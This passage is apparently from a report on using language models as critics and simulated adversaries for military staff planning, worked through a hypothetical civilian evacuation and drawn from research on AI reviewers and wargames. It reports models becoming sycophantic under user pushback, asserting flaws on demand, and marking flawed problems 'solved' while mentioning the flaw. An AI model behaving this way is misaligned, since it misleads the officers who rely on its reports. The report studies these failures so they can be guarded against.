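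Smaller changes in wording may help too. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding that models defer more to a claim in the first person ("I think the port will stay open") than to one in the third person. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises research in which rewriting statements as questions reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did. A staff could therefore turn its assumptions into questions, such as "Will the port stay open for 72 hours?", before giving them to the model.

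It is less obvious whether the model should be given the staff's reasons. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a system in which some copies of a model argue that a piece of software has a security flaw and others try to disprove it. In the first round, the opposing copies are given only the claim, so that the argument for it cannot steer them. Later rounds add critics that have been given everything. A staff could copy this by running one session with only the mission and timetable, and another that includes its reasoning so that the model can look for flaws in it.

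### The role instruction

It is better to ask a model to find a plan's flaws than to ask whether the plan is good. *FLAWS* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Liu and Shah, in which models reviewing scientific papers were poor at finding flaws when asked for a general review, and did better when told to look for errors. Those models are now very old, but asking for errors is an easy change to make. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) suggests that the prompt should also redefine the model's relationship to the user, so that the model stops behaving like a compliant assistant.

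*IACDM* (2026), which sets out a method for developing software with AI, argues that even a request for criticism produces superficial remarks unless the prompt lists the areas the critic has to cover. A lesson published by Small Wars Journal (2026) seems to conflict with this, arguing that overly detailed prompts can stifle a model's reasoning and introduce bias. The two are compatible if the prompt lists the areas to examine without suggesting what the problems are. For example, "examine how the port operates" leaves the model to find the problems itself, while "check whether the pilots might leave" will almost certainly produce an objection about pilots.

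The role instruction should also set the critic's tone and limits. One prompt in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) instructs the model to be direct without being combative, to skip unnecessary praise and to stop once it has made its point. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), where models assess essays, the model playing the skeptic may only criticise, not give a score. That restriction would also suit a military staff, because a busy officer who sees "8 out of 10" may not read the objections.

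The role instruction for the evacuation might read: "Review the attached plan for reasons it could fail. Cover the port, the road, the number of passengers, the receiving country and armed groups. Do not rewrite the plan, propose another or give a score. If you find no serious problem in one of these areas, say so."

### Four techniques as instructions

Besides the role instruction, which specifies what to look at, officers can give the model a technique for how to search. The red-team handbooks already describe several that can be turned into prompts.

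To test a plan's key assumptions, UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook* has the team write down every premise the plan needs, stated or unstated, and ask why each must be true, whether it holds under all conditions and what might undermine it. A prompt based on this method could be: "List every claim that has to be true for this timetable to work, including claims the plan does not state. For each one, name the step that depends on it and what happens if it is false."

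A stricter version goes through the plan action by action. A prompt in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), written for formal planning problems, has the model check the preconditions of each action, apply the action and record the resulting state before moving on. In the evacuation, this would reveal the problem with the bridge as soon as the first bus left the stadium, and the problem with the immigration office when the first ferry docked.

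The list may be long, so UFMCS suggests numbering the assumptions, drawing a line between any two that affect each other and starting with the one that has the most lines. Here that is probably the one about the port, because militia fire could close it, the buses are useless without it, and more passengers would need it for longer. The last step in the British handbook is to rate each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. Officers should do the rating themselves, because a model can provide general information, such as that pilots often flee a war, but can't call the harbour master to check the local situation.

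The British version of the premortem starts from a definition of failure, lists the immediate causes and traces each one back to an action or decision in the plan. A prompt for the evacuation might be: "It is hour 72 and 1,500 civilians are still in the city. Give the immediate causes, and trace each back to a decision in this plan that we could change."

If 1,500 people are left behind, the ferries missed three sailings. They may have missed them because they could not berth after the pilots left, and the pilots may have left because the plan offered their families no places. The staff can change that decision in an afternoon. Tracing the causes this far guards against the habit Gandhi found of blaming the imagined failure on bad luck. UFMCS recommends running the premortem just before wargaming. Officers should write down their own reasons before they read the model's.

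In a premortem, people ask why a decision might turn out to be incorrect. *Could you be wrong* (2025) puts the same question to a model about its own answer. A staff could use this question to make the critic model re-examine its objections before people review them.

A language model can be prompted to trace a plan's second-order effects, which are the consequences of its consequences. The nearest procedure in the British handbook is "outside-in" thinking, in which planners list the political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental factors that may affect the plan or be affected by it. The prompt has to ask for a chain of effects: "For each action in the plan, say who will notice it, what they are likely to do and how that affects the later steps. Mark every link that is a guess."

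Suppose the task force announces the assembly point by radio. Unregistered residents also go to the stadium and the crowd fills the bridge, so the buses arrive late and the ferries either wait or sail half empty. The pilots hear the same broadcast, conclude that the city is about to fall, and go home to pack. A list of separate assumptions might not show that the plan's own announcement could set off three of its weaknesses.

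Long chains of consequences are usually improbable, even when they are easy to believe. If each of four links has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 24% chance. Some evidence suggests that prompting a model to consider delayed consequences works, at least when the model is writing the plan. In *SIMMER* (2026), adding a set of foresight checks to the planning prompt reduced GPT-5.4's failures by about 1.5 per plan over 100 tasks. Delayed failures fell by about 0.6 per plan, and irreversible failures fell by about 0.2 from an average of 0.55. The model was checking its own plan before writing it, which is easier than finding what somebody else has missed.

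A language model can be set up to criticise a plan by writing open questions that the staff has to answer. For example, it writes "How will the ferries berth if the pilots do not come to work?" instead of stating that the pilots may leave. Three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe this use in an article for the Modern War Institute. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, an executive officer in their brigade used a model to produce pointed questions about each part of the operation, such as where the brigade would be most vulnerable while one unit passed through another's lines. The officer took the questions into the meeting where the staff coordinated its plan.

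*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), the winning entry in a competition to generate critical questions, defines them as questions that reveal the assumptions behind an argument's premises. Its prompt specifies simple questions, one per line, with no explanation of why they matter. That keeps the list short, but a staff under pressure may want the explanation, because the questions alone don't show which are most urgent. A prompt for staff use should also rule out questions that officers can answer with a yes, such as "Have you considered the pilots?", because the meeting can then move on without discussing the problem.

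### A vague objection and a usable one

Whichever technique the staff uses, a model can easily produce criticism like this: "The plan relies heavily on a single port, which may pose risks if the situation changes. Consider developing contingency options." This is true, but it would apply to any evacuation through a single port. *TADDLE* (2026), a system for detecting poor AI-written reviews of scientific papers, treats criticism as defective if it is vague and gives no specific direction for improvement, or if it has no support from the reviewed paper's data.

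A usable version of the objection would read, "The plan assumes that local pilots and tug crews will keep working for 72 hours. If they leave, the ferries cannot berth, and every twelve hours of closure strands 1,000 people because the timetable has no spare sailing. Ask the harbour master how many pilots intend to stay, and ask both ferry captains whether they can berth without help." This version states the assumption, the consequence and the evidence that would settle it. Unlike the vague version, it can turn out to be wrong. If both captains say they can berth unaided, the staff can drop most of the objection.

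The prompt can require these three parts for every objection and limit the number of objections. *PreFlect* (2026) tells its critic to flag no more than two errors, and only ones that would make the task fail. Two is probably too few for this plan, which has five weaknesses, but some limit is sensible when officers have to investigate every objection.

### What the staff does with each objection

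Someone has to check the facts first. The captains at Fort Polk found that their AI tools had inverted phase lines, added control measures that were not in the original order and got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes, all in polished prose. They recommend naming a person to validate each kind of product. For the evacuation, the naval officer would check the objection about pilots and the engineer the one about the bridge, each with a deadline. If the model had also objected that the harbour's channel was unlit at night, the naval officer could find the lights on the chart and strike the objection out.

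An objection that survives can lead the staff to change the plan, prepare a branch or accept the risk. The staff might change the plan by reserving ferry places for the pilots' families, or prepare a branch for lifting people off a beach if the port closes. Accepting the risk is the commander's decision, so the objection has to reach the commander. Gerber's rule that planners record why they set aside a human red team's finding also suits a model's objections. The record might say that the staff kept its assumption about the militia because it had no time to open a channel to the militia's leaders. Anyone reviewing the plan a day later could then check whether that was still true.

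If officers skip this work, the critic may do harm. The British handbook warns that when a team doesn't take its devil's advocate seriously, the exercise can increase confidence in a plan that nobody has really tested. A page of AI objections attached to an order could easily have that effect.

### Choices in the design

A critic that always objects guarantees that somebody argues the other side, but it will also find fault with a sound plan. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 assessed a reasonable business argument ten times and never asserted a flaw. After the model had stored a note from an earlier conversation in which a student had asked for strict criticism, it asserted a flaw with all ten versions of the note. It called one move in the argument a straw man, though it had praised the same move as wise without the note. It is safer to require the model to examine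 every area but allow it to find no flaws. The self-critique prompt for planning problems lets the model conclude that a plan is correct, but only after it has verified every step.

Using several critics widens the search if each has different things to look for. Giving one model five job titles does not achieve much, and *IACDM* calls the resulting diversity illusory unless each round has its own criteria. Agreement among the critics is also weak evidence. In Agarwal's project, ten AI agents acting as reviewers unanimously confirmed a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but a single test of the software showed that the flaw did not exist. Similarly, if ten critics agree that the harbour pilots will leave, a call to the harbour master would still provide better evidence.

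If a model helped to draft the plan, a different model should probably criticise it. Agarwal cites research which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In one part of the project, a critic from another developer found errors in 3 of 19 software fixes that reviewers from the original model family had approved. But the overall gain was small. Across all the projects, critics from other families caught about five false findings that earlier stages had let through, or 3% of everything the system rejected.

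The model used as a critic must also be capable enough to tell sound work from flawed work. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that the weakest model reviewing mathematical solutions often restated the reasoning in polished language and declared it correct. Reviewer models also reported errors in correct solutions. This could be a problem for armed forces if the models on their closed networks are weaker than commercial ones.

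The brigade at Fort Polk built its courses of action by hand, at the map, before turning to the AI's questions. This order protects officers from anchoring, or staying too close to the first proposal they see. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an investment tool that uses the same order. Users first write down what they want to do and why, and the AI then inserts its comments into their text. A staff can use a critic before it has a draft if the critic questions only assumptions. UFMCS considers the assumptions check most useful at the start, and an early question about the embassy register would keep the staff from building a timetable around the wrong number.

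The staff must also choose between a single report and a continuing exchange. In a conversation, officers can correct a misunderstanding or ask for detail, but they can also talk the model out of a good objection. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" can make models change their answers 46% of the time, and cites a finding that models are more sycophantic when a user gives conversational feedback than when the prompt sets an evaluation task. Newer models may be less easily swayed. An officer who types "the harbour master says it will be fine" has offered reassurance but no new fact about the pilots, so the prompt can tell the model to withdraw an objection only when it receives new evidence, and to name that evidence. After revising the plan, the staff should start a new session. Agarwal cites experiments in which reviewers starting afresh did better than those continuing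 in the same session, and extra rounds made the reviews worse.

### The "Chief Skeptic"

In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, retired officers who work at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, propose a permanent AI staff member, the "Chief Skeptic", for military planners and national security leaders. It would make leaders compare competing hypotheses, and it would reject phrases like "we feel strongly" and demand probabilities and data. They argue that before the Challenger space shuttle launch it would have asked for the calculated probability of catastrophic failure, and that a number would have made the decision to launch nearly indefensible. They do not report testing the idea.

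Asking for probabilities can expose a disagreement that the word "likely" would hide, such as when one evacuation planner gives the port a 95% chance of staying open and another gives it 60%. But nobody has good data on how often harbour pilots desert a city under threat, so both numbers are guesses that a commander may mistake for measurements. The competing-hypotheses method doesn't guarantee reliable judgements either, as Mandel and colleagues' experiment with analysts showed.

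Woolley and McConnell also describe the sceptic as "incorruptible", which is hard to reconcile with Parikh's results. Almost all the models in that study became more agreeable once the user stated a preference, and a model working permanently on the staff would soon pick up the general's preferences. It would also carry its instruction to be sceptical from one plan to the next, much as Claude carried over the student's request for strict criticism. A staff could avoid both problems by keeping the instructions permanent and giving the model no memory, so that it reviews each plan without any record of earlier dealings with the general.

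## Tests of how good the models' objections are

The Chief Skeptic is still only a proposal, but researchers have tested language models as critics of research papers, arguments and engineering problems. They measure how many real flaws a model finds and how many of its objections are mistaken. These tests do not measure whether people make better decisions after reading the objections, and there is little point in measuring that for a critic that is usually wrong.

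### Recall and precision

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) defines the two standard measures. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic finds, and precision is the share of the critic's objections that point to real flaws.

Suppose a model raises 20 objections to the evacuation plan, and four of them each identify a different one of the plan's five weaknesses. The model's recall is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and its precision is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The other 16 objections are false alarms, like the one about the unlit channel.

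If an officer needs half an hour to check each objection, the 16 false alarms take eight hours. The same officers are also arranging the buses and ferries, and they have 72 hours. Even so, finding four weaknesses is worth eight hours when a single missed sailing leaves 500 people behind. The bigger risk is that the officers lose patience. Someone who has ruled out ten objections in a row may skim the rest, which could include the one about the immigration office.

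A more selective critic might raise five objections, three of them sound, for 60% recall and 60% precision. Checking its two unsound objections wastes only one hour, but it misses two weaknesses instead of one. The first critic is better for a staff that would check all 20 objections, and the second is probably better if the staff would give up halfway.

A model can raise its recall by objecting to more things, so the staff needs to know both recall and precision. Many studies report only one, because the two require different evidence. To measure recall, researchers need to know what the flaws are, so they usually plant errors in a seemingly sound document and count how many the model finds. But the document may also contain errors that nobody planted, so an objection that matches no planted error isn't necessarily wrong. Somebody therefore has to check each objection to measure precision.

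### Two early studies

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries by imitating human critiques. The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some in deliberately misleading summaries written by other people. The results also suggested that the models could detect flaws they did not mention.

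To test OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then compared critiques of the code. They recorded invented bugs and nitpicks separately, because a model can score well on coverage by writing a long critique that mentions everything. The study is too old to show what current models can do, but researchers still use the same basic design.

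### How many flaws newer models find

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, created 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text. The best single system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, also got their best result with GPT-5.5, which found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so a staff might do better today.

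Nguyen and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when they simply asked it to review a whole paper, but 71.6% when a program took it through the paper one passage at a time and kept a running summary of earlier definitions and claims. A staff could have a model review a long order in the same way, one annex at a time.

Limiting the number of objections can hide real flaws. In *FLAWS*, whose 713 planted errors each invalidated a key claim in a paper, GPT-5 included the error among its first three suspected errors 19% of the time and among its first ten 39% of the time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with the newer GPT-5.4. With a limit of five criticisms per paper, GPT-5.4 raised 27% of the sound and important points that human reviewers had made. With a limit of fifteen, it raised 42%. Another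 AI model judged about 95% of the criticisms sound and important under both limits. GPT-5.4 wrote only about seven criticisms on average under the higher limit, so it did not pad the list. For the evacuation plan, a limit of ten or fifteen looks safer than a limit of two or three.

### How many objections are wrong

Kim and colleagues also had 45 scientists judge whether criticisms of published papers were correct. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some came from the papers' original reviewers and others from models. The scientists judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. Among the human reviewers, the figure was 92% for the best on each paper and 79% for the worst.

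On a stricter standard, which also required a criticism to be important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60% and the best human reviewer scored 48%. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. This cap may have helped the models here by making them more selective.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged models' objections to copies of papers with no planted errors. For most systems, less than 10% of the objections were clearly false. But the panel rejected 30% of the leading models' mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of their general objections. If a model flags an arithmetic error in the ferry timetable, an officer should redo the sum before changing the timetable.

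Bianchi and colleagues tested a checker that used GPT-5 twice, first to look for errors and then to remove false alarms. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 errors it reported, a precision of 83%. It also found 60% of 90 planted errors, which is its recall. At those rates, it would find three of the evacuation plan's five weaknesses and usually raise no more than one false alarm.

By these standards, 16 false alarms in 20 objections would be a poor result, but a staff can easily get it by repeatedly asking the model what else is wrong with a plan. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round of review raised the average number of findings from 9.3 to 15.2, while the number of real errors among them rose only from 2.64 to 3.03, so precision fell from 28% to 20%. In one case, only one of the second round's seven new findings was genuine. The others included speculative worries, matters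 of style and hypothetical situations.

A model's severity ratings are a limited guide to which objections to check first. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewing another model's work labelled 70% of their real findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones. Some findings counted as false may have been real defects that nobody had planted, so the labels could be somewhat more reliable than these figures indicate.

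### What carries over to a military plan

None of these tests used a military plan. But a staff plan, like a research paper, is a long document whose later parts depend on earlier claims, so a model that can spot a contradiction between a paper's methods and results can probably spot one between an order and its annexes.

The evacuation plan's weaknesses are harder to find than planted errors because they depend on facts outside the document. For example, the draft never mentions harbour pilots, so it contains no false sentence about them to detect. Finding that weakness requires knowing how large ships enter a harbour and working out what a frightened pilot might do. Recall of around 70% on planted errors therefore probably overstates how many weaknesses of this kind a model would find.

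*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) came closer to staff work, although it tested how well models write a mission analysis, not how well they criticise one. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 requirements for judging the models' briefs. In one crisis, American forces protect Cuban civilians while separate plans for regime change await a decision. The best of the 20 models met 62% of the requirements.

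On average, the models supplied 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that took several documents to work out, and 33% of those they had to infer. They were good at listing constraints (72%) and poor at identifying what the commander would need to know for later decisions (31%). More reasoning effort made little difference. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so it is unclear how far these scores fall below a competent staff's.

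A critic also has to infer what a situation demands, so the 33% figure is a good reason to doubt that a model would find most of the weaknesses in the evacuation plan. It is not an estimate of a critic's recall, though, because a critic has the advantage of starting from a draft and a list of areas to examine.

In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief on one crisis and four out of five on another, in the middle of a sentence and without explanation. A staff should check before an operation whether its model's filter blocks the subject.

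### Sycophancy and disagreement on demand

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 390 conversations on everyday subjects, with a simulated user pushing for a favoured answer. The share of conversations with a sycophantic reply ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was giving up a well-supported position when the user insisted without offering new evidence. About 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a model's first critique of a plan is probably more trustworthy than what it writes after a general has argued with it.

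An instruction to put accuracy first removed most of this, cutting GPT-6 Astra's rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. The models also became colder. In a separate set of conversations, GPT-6 Astra failed to respond properly to the user's feelings 15.5% of the time, up from 0.9%. That matters little to a staff checking a ferry timetable, although officers may be quicker to dismiss a critic they find rude.

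Challenging a model can also improve its answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that models with space to finish their reasoning corrected mistakes under pushback more often than they gave up correct answers. An officer who questions an objection should therefore let the model answer at length rather than demand a yes or no.

Asking a model for harsh criticism can make it less accurate. In *The Memory Trap*, Claude found fault with a sound business argument after saving a user's request for strict criticism. The paper tested five Claude models on 40 sound arguments. Without a saved request, none of the models asserted flaws in more than 4% of the arguments. With one, four of the five asserted flaws in between 46% and 65%. Saved requests for kindness had the opposite effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 26% of fallacies with them and 21% without.

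A note in a model's memory can produce disagreement on demand. An instruction to play a role is not quite the same, but a direct order to object could well have a similar effect. A small test in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) suggests that the choice of role matters. Researchers adjusted the internal activity of a Qwen model to make it behave like different characters, then gave it eight true and eight false claims. As a sceptic it gave the correct fact every time, but as a devil's advocate it left three cases unresolved.

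When models are not asked for criticism, they miss too much. In *RPCBench* (2026), 11 models answered requests for recommendations, some based on a false premise. They noticed 49% of the false premises and wrongly objected to only 0.55% of the sound requests. Telling models to verify helps, at least with older ones. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older open models found 22% of errors when told to verify, up from 12% without the instruction.

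On this evidence, a staff should tell the model to check the plan and put accuracy ahead of agreement, but should not order it to disagree. The staff should also keep the line in the evacuation prompt that allows the model to report no serious problem. These tests did not compare different instructions on the same document, so the staff should test its instructions on a plan it knows to be sound.

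### Objections that would fit any plan

The scientists who worked with Kim and colleagues also commented on the models' reviews. In their 260 comments about weaknesses, the two most common complaints were that a model lacked knowledge of what was normal in the field (54 comments) and that it asked for too much or for things outside the paper's scope (46). In 24 comments, the scientists complained that a review was vague or wordy and gave no clear recommendation.

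GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that CERN, the laboratory where the work was done, keeps such details internal and does not expect authors to publish them. The criticism was reasonable by general scientific standards, but it was of no use to the authors. A model could similarly criticise the evacuation order for not explaining how soldiers should search passengers, when every unit already has a standing procedure for it. Attaching the standing procedures should prevent some of these objections.

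Users of a public review website run by Nguyen and colleagues had similar complaints. They voted for 407 comments and against 283. An AI model sorted the comments they voted against by likely reason, and classed 39% as false alarms, 17% as trivial and 15% as unreasonable requests for detail. Only 2.5% of all comments received a vote, so the users who voted may not be typical.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared AI reviews with human reviews of the same papers. Humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. The AI systems concentrated on details. If models treat plans the same way, one might check every ferry load but not whether the civilians should leave by sea, so officers still need to ask that themselves.

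### Errors that the drafter and the critic share

A model can be a poor critic of its own work even when it finds many errors. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, models reviewing their own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but they also rejected 35% of correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant improvement in accuracy.

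Self-review did little harm in that experiment because the model revising the answers left 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged. A conscientious staff might do more harm by changing sound parts of a plan in response to the critic's objections.

Models from different companies also tend to raise the same objections. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms that different reviewers had made of the same paper, 21% of the pairs from two AI models made essentially the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans. This is another reason to treat agreement among AI critics as weak evidence.

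The models still differ enough to be worth combining. Pooling the findings of six models raised recall from 71.6% to 83.3% in Nguyen and colleagues' test. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the general-purpose models together caught 91. Running the same model three times caught no more than running it once. But pooling produces a lot to read. The runs that Litvak lists produced more than 3,200 findings on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates. A staff would need to merge the duplicates before giving the findings to anyone to check.

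A second model also adds false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, about 9% of the false alarms came from differences in what the reviewing model had learned in training. In most of these, the model flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A model reviewing a military plan might make the same mistake about a radio that entered service after the model's training ended.

Pooling models' objections cannot reveal errors that every model misses, and tests with planted errors may underestimate how many such errors there are. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, one AI model invented the errors and another selected which to keep. They acknowledge that this may have favoured errors that models easily detect.

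### Missing information

All seven errors that no system detected in Litvak's test were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would wonder whether they had left out inconvenient results, but none of the systems flagged this possibility.

Omissions were also the main problem in *MA-Bench*, where they made up 60% of the points that models failed to supply. Incorrect or unsupported statements made up less than 2%. An officer could check every sentence of such a brief and find little wrong with it. An omission concerning Taiwan at the US Army War College shows that military users face this problem in practice.

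Models also make the opposite mistake and report that something is missing when it is there. Scientists mentioned this in 37 of their comments to Kim and colleagues. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-pollution paper for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to models losing track of material spread across long papers and many files. A plan with a dozen annexes could lead to the same mistake, so an officer should search the annexes before acting on an objection that something is missing.

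Sometimes a model notices a flaw but doesn't state it clearly in its conclusion. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one, a gauge showed the end of a beam moving down when the other data meant it had to move up. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 problems. Three other recent models together failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 attempts. In 11 of those 12, the reply mentioned the flaw and solved a corrected version of the problem, but still marked the original as "solved".

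A commander who read only the verdict would have missed all 11. Yang and Wang later retested four models with a form that let them mark a problem as "flawed" and asked them to name and explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three solved fewer of the valid ones. A staff that uses a similar form should ask for the defects before any verdict and have an officer read the explanations, because a model could mention the harbour pilots in its fourth paragraph and still report that the plan is feasible.

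## Language models arguing the adversary's side

One weakness in the evacuation plan is its assumption that the militia near the harbour will hold its fire. The planners expect this because they would fear foreign condemnation in the militia's place, which is mirror-imaging. The staff cannot check the assumption by phoning the harbour master, but they can have a language model argue against the plan from the militia's side.

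Armies have long used red cells, groups of officers who play the enemy. A staff can give a language model the same role. The staff first asks the model what the adversary wants and what constrains it. The staff then describes each of its own moves in the operation and asks how the adversary would respond. It can also ask the model directly how the adversary would defeat the plan.

In reply, a model might describe a militia commander who wants foreign governments to accept the militia as the city's rulers, is short of ammunition and ignores the foreign press. When the staff describes buses leaving the stadium, the model might have the militia set up a checkpoint on the bridge and charge every bus a toll. The militia would hold its fire, as the planners expected, but a twelve-hour delay would leave 1,000 people behind.

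During the turn-by-turn game, the staff should give the model only what the militia could find out, such as the radio announcement and the sight of the buses. When asking the model how to defeat the plan, the staff can give it the whole order, since it will find more weaknesses that way. But the real militia has not read the order, so some of these attacks will be cleverer than anything the task force is likely to meet.

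The toll is a plausible move, meaning one the real opponent could make for reasons it might have. A forecast would state what the opponent will do, or how likely each option is, and researchers can check the accuracy of forecasts only by comparing a good number of them with events. The small-boat attack in Millennium Challenge 2002 exposed a weakness in the American fleet whether or not any real commander in the Gulf would have tried it. Similarly, a plausible checkpoint is reason enough to send someone to look at the bridge. But rerouting every bus would make the drive much longer, so the staff would first need some idea of how likely the checkpoint is.

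### The Arctic wargame

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes in detail a crisis exercise in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The National Security Institute at George Mason University, in Virginia, ran the exercise in November 2025 to test the model rather than the human participants. It invited fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries to manage the crisis with Russia.

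In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform anchors inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard, escorted by ships from Russia's Northern Fleet. The NATO players had to work out whether this was a commercial venture or a military encroachment, and the organisers deliberately left gaps in what both sides knew. Each turn, the players had thirty minutes to reach a majority decision. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, although individual countries could still act. Both sides made their opening moves simultaneously, then responded to each other over four more turns. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

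The institute used a prompt, without special training, to make the model weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and the risk of escalation, then produce a single national decision. The prompt gave Vladimir Putin's regime the most weight and the ministries and intelligence services less. An escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home, counted against riskier actions. The weights could shift slightly during play. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force.

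When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, the model had Russia block the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protest to the UN Security Council and ban exports of Arctic crude oil. Russia also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. Elsewhere in the game, Russia invented a legal basis for its presence and sent unmanned vehicles to map weak points in undersea cables.

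These moves divided the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who urged restraint for fear of losing the public argument. Their disagreement is useful to planners even if Russia would have acted differently, because the players were real officers from the countries that would have to decide.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then assessed the model's behaviour. They recognised the ambiguity, deniable operations and legal pretexts as Russian habits, but found the model's Russia too sensible. It made no nuclear threats, never had Putin privately pressure another leader, and did nothing disproportionate. One specialist said the model was logical and measured, which the Kremlin often is not. Its operations also ran smoothly, without the supply failures, corruption and misleading reports to superiors that hamper real Russian forces.

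The model also made plain errors. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on the 1974 SOLAS convention, a treaty on safety at sea. The gamemaster's check missed the mistake, and the Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the treaty provides for no such zones. The model offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Russia does not export to Poland, and proposed an environmental conference that served no visible Russian aim. Some players felt that the pressure would have come whatever NATO did, and reviewers complained that the model did not explain why it had chosen one action over another.

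Wolfe concludes that the model did well at forcing the kind of difficult choices a human red team would. No human red team played the same scenario, so this is an impression, and the institute was assessing its own design. The judgement is also partly circular, because the institute's scoring included an escalation penalty that rewarded actions short of open conflict, and this produced at least some of the behaviour that reviewers recognised as Russian. Wolfe acknowledges that the penalty also encouraged the caution the reviewers disliked.

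For future games, Wolfe suggests giving the model a clear objective and a profile of the leader that includes tolerance for risk and sensitivity to humiliation. The model would also have to list the alternatives it rejected. The profile would probably make for a livelier opponent, but somebody on NATO's side has to write it, and the model will reproduce any misjudgement of Putin it contains. ChatGPT 4.0 was already dated when the institute used it. A current model would be less likely to get the treaty wrong, but it is much less clear that it could predict what Putin would do.

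### Enemy reactions at the Command and General Staff College

Also in November 2025, 32 officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in Kansas used a model to wargame their own plans. Instructors and students who ran the exercise describe it in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. The officers had spent three days planning an operation in the Indo-Pacific against an enemy of comparable strength. On 12 November they entered their units' tasks into a spreadsheet turn by turn. The model had access to the scenario, military doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of missile hit probabilities. It returned 800 to 1,200 words on the outcome of each turn, including both sides' losses.

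The officers checked each result in a huddle of 60 to 90 seconds. A photograph in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), an Army press release, shows them reviewing the "red reaction", the enemy's response. They repeatedly had to make the enemy more dangerous because the model underestimated how many missiles would arrive at once. They also corrected optimistic estimates of losses. According to the article, earlier versions had "unacceptable Blue bias", meaning they favoured the friendly side too much.

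A red cell is supposed to criticize a plan more harshly than the planners do, but here the planners had to be harsher than the model. These officers had missile tables to check against and knew that their instructors were watching. A tired staff that liked its plan might accept a weak portrayal of the enemy, particularly with only 90 seconds to review it.

The two groups using AI completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working without it completed one or two. In the sixth turn, the model found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed, although the shortage was on their own side, not the adversary's. The article also reports that the officers using AI identified 40% more risks and alternative branches than the others, but it does not explain how these were counted or whether the extra risks were real.

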